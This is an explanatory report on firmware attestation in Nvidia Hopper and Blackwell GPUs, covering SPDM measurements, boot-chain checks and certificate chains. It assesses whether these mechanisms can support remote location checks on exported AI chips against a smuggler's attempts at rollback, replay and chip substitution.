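# Firmware attestation on Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and whether a location check can rely on it

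## Why a location check depends on a GPU's firmware

A data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip on which companies train and run AI models) contains several small processors beside its arithmetic cores. These processors start the chip, manage its memory and protect its secret keys, and they run their own software, called firmware. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and the Blackwell generation after them can sign a report of their firmware and settings. Nvidia designed this feature for customers who rent GPUs in other people's data centres, and policy researchers have since proposed using it to help check where a chip is. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but some buyers smuggle them anyway. An exporter or government agency that could check a chip's location remotely would have a better chance of noticing. Such a check depends on software,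 which the chip's owner has the best opportunity to change.

### How the check works, and where it is weak

The location check with the most support among researchers measures network delay. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a challenge over the network and times the reply from the chip's end. Because no signal travels faster than light, the elapsed time sets an upper limit on the distance between the two. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) gives the example of a landmark signalling a chip that should be in Malaysia, which responds with its authenticated identity. GPS is an alternative, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that attackers can spoof GPS signals and that the signals often fail to get through a data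 centre's walls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) compared several methods and found delay the most promising, and later work on AI chips builds on it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that engineers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100 and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own version.

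A short delay shows only that some machine near the landmark answered. The location verifier (the party that wants to know where the chip is) needs to know that a particular GPU answered, which the delay cannot show. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* likewise says that measuring the round trip is the easy part and that the challenge is determining whether the ping is correct.

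According to an unsigned implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven academics, most AI accelerators cannot run the location-check protocol, so a CPU in the same server runs it for them. The plan therefore requires that the CPU only relay messages the GPU has signed, and that it have no way to copy the GPU's credentials or generate such messages itself. If the signing key were instead stored with the program on the CPU, the owner could copy it to a cheap computer next door to the landmark, ship the GPU abroad, and pass every check. GPU firmware that leaked the key would allow the same attack. In both cases the timing measurement would be accurate but would not show where the GPU is, because the response would come from code other than the code the location verifier expected.

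Location checking would also add code to the firmware. The first step in Avellar and Grunewald's plan is a firmware update that gives each chip secret keys, stores them securely and opens a narrow interface through which the chip can respond to landmarks. Citing Brass and Aarne, they put the development cost at under $1 million, less than the $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. But an owner may decline to install the update, or later remove it, and a location verifier would want a way to detect this.

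### Where the code lives

A GPU's firmware consists of several pieces of code in different places, and two other pieces that matter for a location check are outside the GPU.

| Code | Where it sits | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS | Flash memory on the GPU board | Small processors inside the GPU |
| Driver-loaded firmware | Files on the host machine's disk | Chiefly the GSP, inside the GPU |
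| Kernel driver | The host machine's disk | The CPU |
| Monitoring agent | The host machine's disk | The CPU, as a program above the driver |

The Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* describes the VBIOS as a series of images in the GPU's ROM. Start-up firmware on the GPU reads it to start the chip's small processors before any driver loads, and the driver reads it again afterwards. Despite the word ROM, an owner can rewrite this memory, which is how VBIOS updates work.

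The GPU does not permanently store the second body of code. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* describes files that come with the driver and sit in an ordinary Linux folder named after the driver's version. When the driver starts, it copies the firmware images into the host's memory and points the GPU to them, and the GPU checks their signatures before running them. An owner who installs last year's driver therefore also gets last year's firmware.

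Nvidia moved a good deal of the old driver into these files. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes a note in which the company describes its driver as split between a part on the host's CPU and a part on the GPU. The owner can read and change the part on the CPU, the kernel driver. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at IBM and Ohio State University studied the system by adding tracing code to Nvidia's open-source driver and watching what it sent to the chip. An owner with worse intentions could alter the driver too. The owner could also alter the monitoring agent, a program that collects facts about the GPUs in a server and sends them to whoever watches over the fleet. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service uses such an agent.

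Inside the GPU, three small processors matter for security:

- The FSP (Foundation Security Processor) starts as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the host's CPU, and has finished its own secure start-up before the driver loads, as the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains. It then checks the firmware that the driver sends.
- The GSP (GPU System Processor) is the GPU's control centre, which initialises the chip and manages its resources.
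- SEC2 (the Secure Processor) handles security functions, and on Gu and colleagues' reading it alone can use the device identity key, the secret key that Nvidia fuses into each GPU at manufacture.

That last attribution is an inference. According to a 2023 conference talk, the FSP produces the attestation report, but according to Nvidia's patents, SEC2 does. Because the firmware is closed, Gu and colleagues could not confirm which is right. They add that it makes little difference to security, since both processors are in the part of the chip that users must trust anyway.

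### Attestation in miniature

Attestation is a device's signed statement about its identity, firmware and configuration, which someone else checks. It is easier to understand using an imaginary device with a single firmware file.

The maker computes and publishes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Suppose the hash begins 9c41. Each time the device starts, a small routine in read-only memory computes the hash of the file actually present and records the result, which is called a measurement. To check the device, a stranger sends it a nonce, a fresh random number such as 5518. The device joins 5518 to the recorded 9c41 and adds a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with the matching public key.

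The stranger still has to find out whether the public key belongs to a real device or to a forger's laptop. The maker supplies a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to a device from its factory. The maker signs the device's certificate with the factory's key, and signs the factory's certificate with its master key. The stranger keeps her own copy of the master public key and checks each signature from the device up to that key. Engineers call this checking a certificate chain.

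Each ingredient blocks one kind of cheating. An altered file gives a measurement other than 9c41. A recording of yesterday's answer contains yesterday's nonce. An answer signed with a forger's own key has no certificate leading to the maker. Only the routine in read-only memory goes unchecked, because nothing runs before it that could measure it. The stranger has to trust the maker about that routine, which is called a root of trust.

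The nonce shows only that the device signed the statement recently. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document from the Internet's main standards body, warns that a device may have gathered the values in a statement long before signing them. The imaginary device hashed its file at start-up, which could have been months ago. If an attacker has since used a bug to insert code into the running firmware, the device will still sign 5518 and 9c41.

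Birkholz and colleagues also supply the standard names for the roles in attestation. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against reference values, such as 9c41, and issues a result, which the relying party uses to make a decision. For GPUs, the attester is the chip, the verifier may be Nvidia's cloud service for checking reports, and the relying party is the location verifier. The attester's side can fetch the result and present it to the relying party, like a citizen showing a passport, or the relying party can collect the evidence and send it to the verifier, like an employer running a background check. A suspect owner has less to handle in the second arrangement.

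Nvidia itself certifies the keys, publishes the reference values and runs a service that compares reports with them. A US agency might be comfortable with that, but Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same checks could one day support international agreements on AI, and a foreign government might want its own verifier. Nvidia describes the process as independent confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". Keys and hashes support the first two claims fairly directly, but they don't establish the third, because firmware can match its published hash and still contain a bug.

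### The tenant's enemy and the location verifier's

GPU attestation came to market as part of confidential computing, which Nvidia introduced with Hopper. Nvidia designed it for tenants, such as a hospital that wants to process patients' records on a cloud company's GPUs without the cloud company seeing them. Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) sets out three goals: the host must not be able to read the tenant's code and data, the host must not be able to alter them, and simple physical attacks, such as probing the cable between CPU and GPU, must not leak them. The tenant's work runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the rest of the host, and the GPU runs in confidential computing (CC) mode. Before the tenant trusts the GPU with any code or data, software in the virtual machine requests and checks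 an attestation report.

Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host's operating system, watches and changes the traffic to the GPU, rewrites the VBIOS, updates the firmware, and pulls GPUs out and plugs them back in. A smuggler would do all of these things too, so a location verifier gets some benefit from Nvidia's work. But the smuggler's situation differs from that attacker's in several ways.

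A tenant controls the confidential virtual machine and the copy of the driver inside it, so he can trust the verdict his own software reaches. When the chip's owner is the suspect, he is also the tenant, and he chooses the virtual machine, the driver and any checking software that runs there. The location verifier can't rely on that software's verdict unless the verifier can also establish what the suspect's computer is running.

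The owner also has physical access to the chip for as long as he likes. Both Nertney and Gu and colleagues exclude sophisticated physical attacks, which is a reasonable choice for a cloud company with a reputation to lose. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust a device on its own premises and refuse to trust one that belongs to somebody else, as all devices subject to location verification do. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying GPUs by physical quirks of the hardware because someone with physical access could potentially extract the stored keys. Gu and colleagues stress that modern GPU packages are dense, and that opening one to probe the wiring is likely to destroy it. A smuggler with a thousand GPUs can afford to ruin a few, but each GPU has its own key, so a successful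 extraction gives him one false identity and he has to pay again for the next. Whether that is enough protection depends on the standard. Avellar and Grunewald ask only that a mechanism make evasion more expensive, and by that measure requiring a costly laboratory attack on every chip would count as a success.

An unresponsive GPU is also a bigger problem for a location check than for a tenant. Nvidia's design does not guarantee that the GPU will be available, since a host can always cut the power. A tenant whose host does that loses some time and finds another host. For a smuggler, however, not answering is the easiest way to evade a location check, and no attestation report can prevent it. Only a rule that treats silence as a failed check can help. Regulators could enforce that rule with penalties, or the chip could slow down after failed attempts, as the unsigned plan suggests for later.

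Finally, the location verifier needs a report from one particular GPU, while the tenant accepts any genuine GPU in good order. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about office laptops, noting that a company wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of a certain make. Substitution is a real risk. According to a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers after the real equipment had gone to China. The electronic equivalent would be a genuine GPU that stays at the approved site and answers the verifier's requests in place of one that has been moved.

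### Altered firmware and old firmware

Someone may have altered a GPU's firmware, or the firmware may be an unaltered Nvidia release that is years out of date. These two problems are easy to confuse.

Nvidia signs all the firmware, and the GPU checks the signature before it runs anything, so altered code should fail to start. The attestation report is a second safeguard in case that check fails. An old release still passes the signature check, because Nvidia signed it and the signature does not expire. This is why Nertney calls the report critical even though every piece of firmware must pass the check: it lets the user confirm that the versions are the expected ones.

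Replacing current firmware with an older signed release is called a rollback, and it could help a smuggler in two ways. The old release may contain a vulnerability that Nvidia has since fixed, which the smuggler could exploit to do what the signature check would otherwise prevent. Or it may predate the location feature. A chip can resist rollback by refusing any release older than a minimum version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an Nvidia product brief as evidence that the H100 has this protection, but judges the protection probably not secure enough for verifying agreements and says new chips could therefore be needed.

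A verifier needs the measurements of every firmware release Nvidia has made to detect altered firmware. It also needs a list of which releases are still acceptable to detect old firmware. Someone has to set the cut-off for that list and decide how long owners get to update.

### What has to hold

A location verifier can rely on Nvidia's reports to reject tampered or outdated firmware only if five conditions hold. If any one of them fails, a determined owner can get such firmware past the check.

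1. The report comes from a genuine Nvidia GPU. The key that signed it belongs to a chip that Nvidia certified, and nobody has extracted it.
2. The report covers the code that matters. A change to whatever produces the location answer, on the GPU or on the CPU beside it, shows up in a measurement.
3. The report exposes old versions. A superseded release looks different from a current one, and whoever judges the report turns it down.
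4. The location verifier can demand a report from the chips in question. Their model and their mode of operation support it, and the owner cannot refuse without consequence.
5. The report comes from the very chip whose distance the landmarks measured, and from no other GPU in the same rack or in another country.

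## How SPDM asks a device for signed measurements

Nvidia's GPUs produce their reports using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the DMTF, a not-for-profit association of technology companies. SPDM gives a server's owner one way to ask network cards, disks and accelerators from many makers to identify themselves and report their firmware. DMTF published the first version of its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* in 2019 and version 1.4.0 in May 2025. ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) reissues the SPDM documents as an international standard.

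In an SPDM exchange, a requester sends requests and a responder answers them. For a GPU, the responder runs inside the chip and the requester is Nvidia's driver, which runs on the CPU. The GPU's owner, whom a location verifier can't assume is honest, controls that driver. The verifier gets only a copy of the messages, and must judge from it whether the GPU produced the answer and which request it was answering.

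### The order of the messages

An SPDM exchange opens with three requests. GET_VERSION returns the SPDM versions the device supports, GET_CAPABILITIES returns its optional features, and NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS selects the hash function and signature scheme. According to OpenPRoT, an open-source project for security chips, SPDM requires only these three commands and one for retrying when a device is busy. Certificates, challenges and measurements are optional, so a device whose data sheet lists SPDM support may not provide signed measurements. The reply to GET_CAPABILITIES includes a field that shows whether the device can provide signed measurements, only unsigned ones, or none. A remote verifier can use only signed measurements.

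The requester then collects the device's certificate chains, which are stored in up to eight slots. It sends GET_DIGESTS to get a hash of each chain, and then GET_CERTIFICATE to download any chain it doesn't already have. DMTF recommends that the device's own certificate in the first slot expire at the end of the year 9999, so if the device's key is stolen, somebody has to revoke the certificate.

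The requester can then send an optional CHALLENGE request containing a nonce. The device signs the nonce together with the earlier messages, which shows that it holds the private key for its certificate. The reply can include a single hash of all the measurements. Comparing this hash with an earlier one shows whether any measurements have changed, but not which ones.

DMTF recommends at least one successful challenge before any request for measurements, because a measurement request erases the running record that the challenge signature depends on. Without a challenge, no signature covers the certificate messages. *A UEFI System with SPDM* also says the challenge should come first, but notes that some devices return measurements without prior authentication.

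A remote verifier that checks the certificate chain itself loses little by skipping the challenge, because the signature on the measurements also shows that the device has the key.

A requester sends GET_MEASUREMENTS to ask a device for its measurements. It can also send KEY_EXCHANGE, before or after that request, to open an encrypted session, but this is optional.

### The measurement request and its answer

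In SPDM 1.4, a request for signed measurements is 45 bytes long. The first four bytes hold the protocol version, the command and two parameters. The next 32 are a nonce, one byte identifies the certificate slot whose key should sign, and the last eight are for the requester's own use. The requester sets the second parameter to 0 to ask how many measurement blocks there are, to 255 to ask for all of them, or to a number in between to ask for the block with that index. Each block holds one measurement.

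The device answers with the blocks, a 32-byte random number of its own, an optional field for the vendor's data, a copy of the requester's eight bytes, and the signature. Nvidia uses the vendor's field to identify the GPU's driver and firmware versions, as Gu and colleagues found. A block that holds a 48-byte hash looks like this:

| Bytes | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Index of the block | 1 |
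| 1 | Format of what follows | DMTF's own |
| 2 | Length of what follows | 51 |
| 1 | Category, and whether the value is a hash or raw data | Mutable firmware, hash |
| 2 | Length of the value | 48 |
| 48 | The value | 9c41... |

The first parameter in the request is a set of flags. Since SPDM 1.3, one of them lets a requester ask for the measurements as they will be after a stored update takes effect. On a device that supports this, an owner could load up-to-date firmware without activating it, keep running an old release, and have the device sign the future values. The signature also covers the request, so a verifier can detect this by checking the flag, but one that looks only at the measurement blocks could be misled.

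### What the signature covers

The signature on a measurement response has this form:

**signature = Sign(sk, P ‖ H(V ‖ Q ‖ R))**

The symbol ‖ joins byte strings end to end, and H is the hash function the two sides agreed on. V, Q and R form the transcript, the record of messages the device signs. The verifier builds the same transcript from its own copy of the messages, computes the hash, and checks the signature with the public key in the device's certificate.

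| Term | What it is | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| sk | The device's secret key | An impostor without the key producing a signature |
| P | A fixed label giving the SPDM version, the signer's role and the purpose | Someone presenting a signature made for another purpose, such as a challenge, as a signature on measurements |
| V | The opening messages on version, capabilities and algorithms | Someone between the two sides steering them to weaker options unnoticed |
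| Q | The request, including the nonce and the blocks wanted | Someone reusing an old answer, or an answer to a different request |
| R | The response without its signature | Someone editing a measurement on the way |

R also contains the device's own random number, so a requester can never dictate the whole of what the device signs.

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (version 1.3.3, 2025) defines the label P. It is 100 bytes long and contains four copies of a short text that includes the version number. For signed measurements, it ends with the words "responder-measurements signing". Version 1.2 added the label to guard against misuse of signatures, so a device that uses version 1.1 signs without it.

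V protects a location verifier less than it protects a tenant, because a suspect owner runs the requester himself and can openly choose the oldest version and weakest algorithms that the GPU accepts. V still records his choice, and the verifier can set its own minimum.

A requester can also collect several blocks unsigned and ask for a signature only with the last, which reduces the device's work. The transcript then contains all those requests and responses. But if the requester sends any other kind of message in between, both sides restart the transcript, and the signature does not cover the blocks collected before that point. DMTF therefore recommends verifying the signature before using the measurements. A location verifier can avoid the problem by accepting only reports in which the requester asked for every block and a signature in a single request.

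### Replaying an old answer

Suppose the imaginary device whose current firmware has the hash 9c41 uses SPDM. It returns two blocks. One contains that hash, and the other contains a security version number, currently 7, which the device's maker raises when a release fixes a security flaw. All these values are far shorter than real ones.

The verifier picks the nonce 5518 and asks for all measurement blocks with a signature. The device returns the measurements 9c41 and 7, adds its own random number e07a, and signs the transcript of the exchange. The verifier assembles the same transcript, hashes it to 3b8d, and confirms that the signature matches. Both measurements are on the verifier's list of accepted values, so the device passes.

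A month later, the owner has rolled back to an older release with hash 2a6e and security version number 5. The verifier sends a new nonce, c903. The owner intercepts the request and sends back last month's response.

| | First check | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's nonce | 5518 | c903 |
| Firmware hash in the response | 9c41 | 9c41 |
| Security version number in the response | 7 | 7 |
| Device's random number | e07a | e07a |
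| Transcript hash the verifier computes | 3b8d | e615 |
| Transcript hash the signature fits | 3b8d | 3b8d |

The measurements look correct, but the verifier includes its own request, which contains the nonce c903, in the transcript. The transcript hashes to e615, and the old signature does not verify against that hash.

The owner could instead send the whole of last month's transcript, including the request. The signature matches that transcript, but the verifier rejects it because the request contains 5518 and the verifier sent c903. If he changes 5518 to c903 in the old request, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. He needs a new signature over c903, and his device will only produce one that also covers 2a6e and 5. The nonce doesn't prevent him from sending c903 to another genuine device that runs the current firmware.

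This protection depends on the verifier choosing the nonce and keeping it unpredictable. An owner who could guess next month's nonce could collect the signature now, while his device still runs the current release, and present it later. DMTF recommends a random value but does not require one. A random 32-byte nonce has 2^256 possible values, too many to guess. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, a guide to the company's network processors, likewise asks for a random 32-byte nonce to prevent replay.

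A new signature can still cover old measurements, since many devices hash their firmware only at start-up. A flag in a device's SPDM capabilities reply indicates whether it can take fresh measurements on request. If it cannot, a requester that wants fresh ones has to reset the device first, and the standard does not specify how. A tenant can restart a rented GPU, but a location verifier would have to ask the owner to do it and would then need evidence that the owner had.

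### Categories of measurement and versions of SPDM

Each block carries a code for the kind of thing it measures. Intel's published SPDM definitions show that devices could return measurements from version 1.0. The list of categories has grown since then.

| Code | Category | SPDM version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Code in read-only memory | Before 1.2 |
| 1 | Mutable firmware, which an update can replace | Before 1.2 |
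| 2 | Hardware configuration | Before 1.2 |
| 3 | Firmware configuration | Before 1.2 |
| 4 | Free-form manifest, describing the other blocks | Before 1.2 |
| 5 | Device mode, including debugging access | 1.2 |
| 6 | Firmware version number | Probably 1.2 |
| 7 | Firmware security version number | Probably 1.2 |
| 8 | Running hash, which the device extends with each new item | 1.3 |
| 9 | Information with no bearing on security | Probably 1.3 |
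| 10 | Structured manifest | 1.3 |

DMTF's change log lists device mode among the additions in 1.2, and the running hash and the manifest's structured format among those in 1.3. The log doesn't name the firmware version numbers, but a general entry under 1.2, "more measurement value types", appears to cover them. Their codes fall between those for device mode and the running hash, which is consistent with their being added in 1.2.

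Device mode and the security version number are the most useful of the later categories for a location check. The device mode block can record whether anyone has used invasive debugging on the device since it left the factory. Such debugging might let an owner change running code without changing any hash taken at start-up. The security version number makes old firmware easier to reject. If the minimum is 7, a verifier can reject firmware numbered 5 without looking up its hash in the maker's list of releases.

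It is not clear which version of SPDM Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use. NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, the part of its open-source driver that handles the protocol, relies on DMTF's reference implementation, *libspdm*. That library supports versions 1.0 to 1.4, so the GPUs' version can't be inferred from it. For its network devices, NVIDIA (2025) specifies SPDM 1.1, with a 384-bit hash and a matching elliptic-curve signature. The GPUs may well use 1.1 too, but that is a guess. If they do, their signatures lack the label P, and their blocks cannot use the standard categories for version numbers. A verifier would then have to work out the firmware's age from its hash or from the vendor's extra data.

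### What DMTF leaves to Nvidia

SPDM defines the format of a measurement but leaves most of its meaning to the device's maker. For blocks 1 to 239, DMTF imposes no requirements on what a device measures or how. Two makers can use block 5 for unrelated things, and a device that measured nothing but its read-only start-up code could still comply. A maker can describe its blocks in a manifest, but it also chooses the format of the manifest's contents.

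In a post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes loading a kernel module that he had modified and finding that Nvidia's check of the "driver" measurements still passed. This surprised him because he had assumed that the measurements included a hash of that module, but SPDM does not require Nvidia to include one.

The gap came from the vendor's choice of what to measure, not from his missing a step in the SPDM negotiation, which he raised as a possibility in his post.

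The expected values also come from outside the protocol. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) describes comparing the measurements with them as optional for the requester. A valid signature on an unfamiliar hash shows only that the device reported that hash.

A GPU's measurements can fail to match the maker's list without any tampering, because the list can be wrong or out of date. In an advisory on Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA explains that its memory channel repair feature changes the measurements. Drivers before release 550.127.05 do not recognise the changed values, so a repaired GPU with an older driver can fail attestation. To avoid accusing innocent owners, a location verifier should demand an update and a second report before it treats a mismatch as cheating.

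### The encrypted session is a separate use

Nvidia also uses SPDM to set up encryption between the CPU and the GPU in CC mode. A reply in *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, describes both uses. During start-up, SPDM gives the CPU and GPU shared keys, which the CPU uses to encrypt its later start-up commands. After start-up, a verifier uses SPDM to authenticate the GPU and assess its measurements.

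The session begins with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side sends the other a public value, and both compute the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot work out from the public values. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver does this with the GSP before the GSP's main firmware starts. The two sides then use the shared secret to derive all the keys that protect traffic between them. An H100 has 44 of these keys: six for the GSP, six for SEC2, and 32 for the engines that copy data in and out of the GPU's memory.

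Setting up the session does not check the firmware. SPDM lets the requester ask for a hash of the device's measurements during the key exchange, but NVIDIA's driver does not request one. The driver also fetches the GPU's certificates without validating them. Its checking function accepts every certificate chain, and according to a comment in the code, the verifier is responsible for validation. An encrypted session can therefore be running before anyone has verified that the other end is a genuine GPU. This is safe for a tenant as long as the tenant's software completes attestation before sending anything secret.

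A location verifier gains almost nothing from the session, because the owner under suspicion controls the software at the CPU's end. The driver takes a copy of the shared secret to derive the keys, and an owner who has altered the driver can keep that copy. The keys are also symmetric, so either side can produce any message the other could. If a GPU encrypted its answer to a landmark with these keys, the driver could have written the same answer itself.

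## How the GPU's keys and start-up sequence expose altered firmware

A location verifier can trust a signed measurement only if altered firmware had no chance to falsify the measurement or misuse the signing key. On an H100, that depends on the order in which the GPU's processors start, which processor checks the next one's firmware, and where the signing key comes from. Nvidia has explained parts of this in white papers, talks, patents and forum replies, but it has not published a full specification.

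### How outsiders have studied the H100

Much of the independent evidence comes from the IBM and Ohio State study. An earlier version, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), combined Nvidia's scattered public statements with experiments on H100s. The researchers did much of their work on the kernel driver because it was the only open-source component.

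They changed the driver to log the commands it sent to the GSP and the replies. The log contained numeric codes, which they translated using a list of 1,588 commands from Nvidia's software development kit. They also timed 4,394 data transfers between the CPU and the GSP to find out whether someone watching the host could learn anything from the delays. Transfers of up to 256 bytes took about the same time regardless of size, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

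In another test, they read the GPU's control registers, the small storage cells a host uses to configure and monitor the chip. They made about 4.2 million reads on each of two H100s, one in CC mode and one in normal mode. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with only 0.02% in CC mode, because a firewall in the GPU hides most of the registers in that mode.

These experiments show what a host can observe from outside the chip. They are much weaker evidence about start-up, which happens mostly inside the chip. To study start-up, the researchers relied on the messages the driver sends and on Nvidia's own statements, and they labelled some of their conclusions as speculation. Gu and colleagues ended their conference slides by noting that the proprietary components still make security analysis difficult.

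### From power-on to a running GPU

A reply in a 2024 thread on Nvidia's forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, gives the start-up order as an external security chip (if the board has one), then the FSP, the GSP and SEC2. With details from Gu and colleagues and the Linux kernel documentation, the sequence is roughly this:

1. The external chip, Microchip's CEC1736, starts first. It controls the flash memory on the board, and it checks and loads the FSP's firmware.
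2. The FSP starts from its own boot ROM, whose contents nobody can change after manufacture. The code in the ROM checks the FSP's firmware a second time before running it.
3. The driver sends the FSP a message about the GSP's loader, a small program that Gu and colleagues call the First Mutable Code. The message contains the loader's address in the host's memory, a 384-bit hash, a public key, a signature and the location of the start-up settings. The FSP checks the signature and starts the loader on the GSP.
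4. The loader fetches the GSP's main firmware from the host's memory, checks it and starts it.
5. The GSP checks and starts SEC2.

Both of the GSP's images come from the owner's disk, so the owner can give the GPU any file, and the checks in steps 3 and 4 have to catch a bad one. Gu and colleagues say in one passage that the FSP checks both images itself, and in another that the loader checks the main firmware. The second account matches the Linux kernel documentation. Under either account, the main firmware runs only after the FSP, or code the FSP has approved, has checked it.

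The message in step 3 includes the public key for checking the signature, and the owner controls the driver that sends the message. The owner could therefore sign their own loader and send the matching public key. To prevent this, the FSP must also check that the key is Nvidia's, presumably by comparing it with a value stored inside the chip.

The external chip provides a second check of the flash memory's contents only. It does not check the GSP's images, because those arrive later, from the host. It can also produce its own SPDM report, covering itself and the flash contents, which travels over a separate management channel rather than through the GPU's driver. A location verifier could request this report as well as the GPU's. The owner also controls the management channel and could block the second report, but would need another signing key to forge it.

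Less is known about SEC2 than about the other processors. Gu and colleagues could not determine how the GSP checks SEC2's firmware, or how Nvidia installs and updates it. They guess that Nvidia signs the firmware and that the GSP checks the signature with a key built into the chip. This gap matters because Nvidia's patents describe SEC2 as the processor that uses the device identity key.

### The two keys and the five certificates

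The device identity key sits in the GPU's fuses, tiny elements that Nvidia can set only once. Nertney explains that each H100 has its own elliptic-curve key pair, and that Nvidia keeps the public key but destroys all other copies of the private key. If this is right, someone who broke into Nvidia's systems could not steal the private device keys from there.

The GPU signs its reports with a different key, the attestation key, which it computes again at every full reset. According to Gu and colleagues, it derives this key from a fused secret and measurements of the firmware. In general form:

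**attestation key = F(s, m)**

Here s is the fused secret, m is the firmware measurement, and F is a one-way function, so nobody can compute the secret from the key.

Suppose the imaginary device from earlier starts firmware with the hash 9c41 and computes key A. After a reset with the same firmware, it computes A again, so it never needs to store the key. If someone alters the firmware, the hash becomes 77b0 and the device computes a different key, B. The altered firmware cannot compute A unless it can read s, so the device has to block access to s before that firmware starts.

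B would still be a working key, and the device would certify it with the identity key, just as it would certify a new key after a genuine update. A new key alone therefore doesn't show whether the owner has updated the firmware or tampered with it. The altered firmware could also use B to sign a false statement that its hash is 9c41. To detect this, the code that issues B's certificate has to include the actual hash, 77b0, in the certificate, and the verifier has to compare the certificate with the report.

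Gu and colleagues count five certificates from the GPU's own up to Nvidia's root. In Nertney's description, the device identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, and one or more intermediate certificates sit above the identity key. Together these accounts imply the following chain:

| Certificate for | Signed with |
|---|---|
| Attestation key | Device identity key |
| Device identity key | Nvidia's lower intermediate key |
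| Nvidia's lower intermediate key | Nvidia's upper intermediate key |
| Nvidia's upper intermediate key | Nvidia's root key |
| Nvidia's root key | Nvidia's root key |

The intermediate keys allow Nvidia to certify GPUs in bulk while keeping the root key locked away.

The certificates reach the verifier through software that the owner controls. The driver even assembles the GPU's device certificate, using a public key stored in flash memory, according to the slides of a conference talk by Nvidia and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023, *Hopper Confidential Computing*). An altered driver could insert another public key, but it could not produce Nvidia's signature on the resulting certificate.

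A forger could also create the whole certificate chain on a laptop, with valid signatures throughout and Nvidia's name on the root certificate. As Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier replaces the root certificate in the chain with its own copy of Nvidia's, so the forged chain fails the check. A location verifier that writes its own software has to do the same and check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

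### What signature checks and attestation each catch

A location verifier cannot see the result of a signature check at start-up, because the result stays inside the chip. The verifier uses attestation to learn which signed firmware ran.

| What the owner tries to run | Signature check at start-up | Attestation report |
|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware without a valid signature | Blocks it | None, because the firmware never runs |
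| Altered firmware signed with a stolen Nvidia key | Lets it run | Shows an unfamiliar measurement |
| An old Nvidia release | Lets it run | Shows the old release's measurement |
| The current release, which the owner then subverts through a bug | Lets it run | Shows the expected measurement |

If an owner installs altered firmware without a valid signature, the GPU will not work until he restores a genuine release. If he signs the altered firmware with a stolen key, only attestation can reveal the change.

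### Would a report expose altered firmware?

Suppose an owner wants to run altered firmware on an H100, perhaps to copy a key used for location checks, and still produce a clean report. The argument that he will fail has four premises:

1. The boot ROM is sound, so it correctly checks the first firmware that anyone can replace.
2. Nvidia's signing keys are safe, so nobody else can approve firmware or certify a GPU.
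3. Nobody can extract the fused secret from the chip.
4. The GPU measures each piece of firmware before that piece takes control.

If all four are true, altered firmware either fails to start or leaves a measurement that it can neither erase nor misreport.

#### The boot ROM

Nobody can rewrite the boot ROM, which rules out the simplest way of cheating. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes immutability and formal verification as the foundation of a root of trust. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, would be strong evidence that the ROM cannot be rewritten, but outsiders cannot check what Nvidia has proved about the H100's ROM because the code is closed.

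Because the ROM cannot be changed, Nvidia cannot repair a flaw in it in chips already sold. A serious flaw could let altered FSP firmware run, and that firmware could then approve altered GSP firmware. The external chip helps, since the attacker would also have to get past its check. But the forum reply includes this chip only "if present", and an owner can reach it more easily than circuits inside the GPU because it is a separate part on the board.

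#### Nvidia's signing keys

Nvidia has changed how it authenticates firmware since the Volta generation. According to Nvidia's blog post *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*, the V100 used AES, which uses the same secret key to create and check a proof of authenticity. The chip therefore had to contain a key that could also approve firmware. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list public-key authentication among Hopper's features. With this method, the chip needs only the public key, so taking a GPU apart does not reveal the key that signs firmware.

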